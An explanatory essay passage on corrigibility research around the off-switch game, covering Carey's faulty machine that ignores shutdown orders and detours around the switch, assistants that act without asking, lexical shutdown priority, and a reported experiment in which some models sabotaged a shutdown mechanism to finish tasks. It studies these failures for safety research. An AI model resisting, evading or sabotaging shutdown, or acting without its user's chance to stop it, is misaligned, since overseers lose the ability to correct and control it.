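*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such an error. A machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value the risky route has and tells the machine what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the machine to value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine then values the risky route at 2 or more, so it takes that route whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases,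 which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and add at most 1.9, so the average cannot be positive whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey. It can believe that she is almost always right and still see no reason to stop, because it calculates that the risky route is better under either possibility. No evidence about her preferences can correct the sign. Adam Gleave gives an everyday example in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), a blog post he wrote with Rachel Freedman. A machine that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream will still believe it when you beg for chocolate, because it can conclude that you are reluctant to admit to plain tastes.

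Carey then programs the machine to shut down whenever the person orders it to, without weighing the order against anything else. The person can now tell it to take the safe route, and to shut down if it starts on the risky one. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Obedience in this version depends on one small piece of code that engineers could check, whereas the off-switch theorem requires the whole prior and reward function to be correct.

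A direct command controls what the machine does at the switch, but not whether it gets there. If the faulty machine can take a detour around the point where the person could stop it, it does so, and the losses return. Carey also tries giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. This works if the detour slightly reduces the machine's reward and fails if the detour slightly increases it, for instance because the machine can use the parts of the switch for something else.

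### More rounds, more questions and private information

"Corrigibility" is the usual term in this literature for a machine's willingness to accept correction. The original game lasts one round, and asking the person takes no effort. Freedman and Gleave change these assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, the robot would lose nothing by obeying. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, skip this round, and propose the other action in the next one, which could earn it up to 99. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". If she can say "wait" and still tells the robot to shut down, it has no reason to think that another proposal would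 please her.

In longer games, the person also has to judge longer plans, so she is more likely to make mistakes. The robot could ask her about one small step at a time, but then it would have to interrupt her before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate and touching a cushion. A robot that takes her time into account will sometimes act without asking. In the game with +10 and −8, it waits for a faultless person only if asking her reduces the payoff by less than 4 when it is 50% sure that the action is good, and by less than 0.4 when it is 95% sure.

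Freedman and Gleave find these failures fairly mild. Their robots mostly pause, gather information or skip a question, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that made the person try to switch them off. Gleave says he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action anyway. This is reassuring if the machine's uncertainty is accurate, but Carey's faulty machine does carry out the harmful action.

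A machine also has less reason to accept shutdown when it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) studies an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works either on version 1.0 of the user's operating system or on version 2.0. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

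| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She then knows from being asked that the code is the newer one, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and under it the assistant runs some code without giving the user a chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

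Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can defer less when the user knows more. In a variation on their example, if the user can't see her version number either, always asking is among the best policies. She approves every request, the average payoff is 0.5, and no other policy does better. Once she can see the version number, the best assistant stops asking about the older code. The deference it gives up was worth little, because she was approving everything and so wasn't supervising the assistant.

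Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer if it has no information the user lacks, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, it could say "this is the code for version 1.0". So the problem is probably small for a single command and much larger for an agent that has read thousands of files, since its user can't take in everything it has read.

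### Preferences that look like mistakes

A machine's deference depends on its estimate of how often people are wrong, so the way it makes that estimate matters. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look less reliable than they are. Raters have to choose one of two answers, even when they can neither rank them nor call them equal. A rater in that position may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time.

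Suppose a rater has no preference between the options in 20% of the pairs she sees and chooses at random, but never makes a mistake on the rest. If she sees every pair twice, she contradicts herself on 10% of them. A machine that assumes she always has a preference and errs at a constant rate will estimate that rate at about 5%. In the game with +10 and −8, a machine that is 95% sure its action is good stops deferring when the rater's error rate is above 4%, so it would stop deferring to this rater even though she has made no mistakes.

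Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to allow for *incomplete preferences* by letting people say that they can't compare two options. Building on their earlier *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), they also prove that when a person is only boundedly rational, a machine can stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. In this result, uncertainty is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

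For the guarantee, they use a different idea and give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over the task. The machine first compares two actions by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only if they are equal on that, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. No amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown. The machine would let the person stop it even if it were 99.9% sure that she was wrong.

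In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi uses a similar ranking with five separate scores: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task performance. He describes it as the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, with guarantees that cover several steps and partial information. The score for keeping the switch accessible addresses the detour that defeated Carey's simple command.

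These proposals abandon much of the original idea, because a designer decides that deference comes first and the machine doesn't work it out from its uncertainty about what people want. They would make the driverless car obey the toddler unless someone also specified whose orders count. They also assume that engineers can install a ranking, so Shah's point that training doesn't determine how a learned program reasons applies here too.

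### What deference in language models rests on

Language-model developers have also stated the priority directly. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to pursue self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals in themselves, and to stay within the scope of action they have agreed with the user. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, and generally to put this ahead of its other values. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to help, but it may not resist oversight by lying, sabotage or escape.

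Anthropic does start from uncertainty about its models, because its training methods are imperfect and any model might have mistaken values without knowing it. But the constitution asks for a commitment that holds even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. This avoids the problem in the table, where the machine stops deferring as it becomes confident, though whether Claude keeps the commitment depends on its training.

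Models don't always follow such rules in tests. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which a model working through a series of tasks was warned that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is where developers put instructions that are meant to take precedence.

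Newer models have replaced the ones tested. The experiment doesn't test the off-switch theorem, because none of the machines in it computes a belief over goals, but it does count against relying on an instruction alone. A machine that treated the instruction as evidence of what people wanted should have given it at least as much weight in the system prompt as elsewhere.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether a language model's stated uncertainty about its user's goals changes how readily it accepts correction. A fairly simple test would give an agent the same order to stop in every trial, vary how clearly the user had explained what she wanted and how often she had been wrong before, and ask the agent how sure it was. If the agent deferred because of the off-switch calculation, it would obey less often when it was confident and the user seemed unreliable. These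 changes should make little difference if its deference came from a trained habit or a written norm.

An assistant that adjusts its clarifying questions to such changes is better than one that asks them out of habit. But a developer would probably prefer an assistant that stops out of habit when told to, because stopping usually does little harm and people most need to stop a model when it is confidently wrong.
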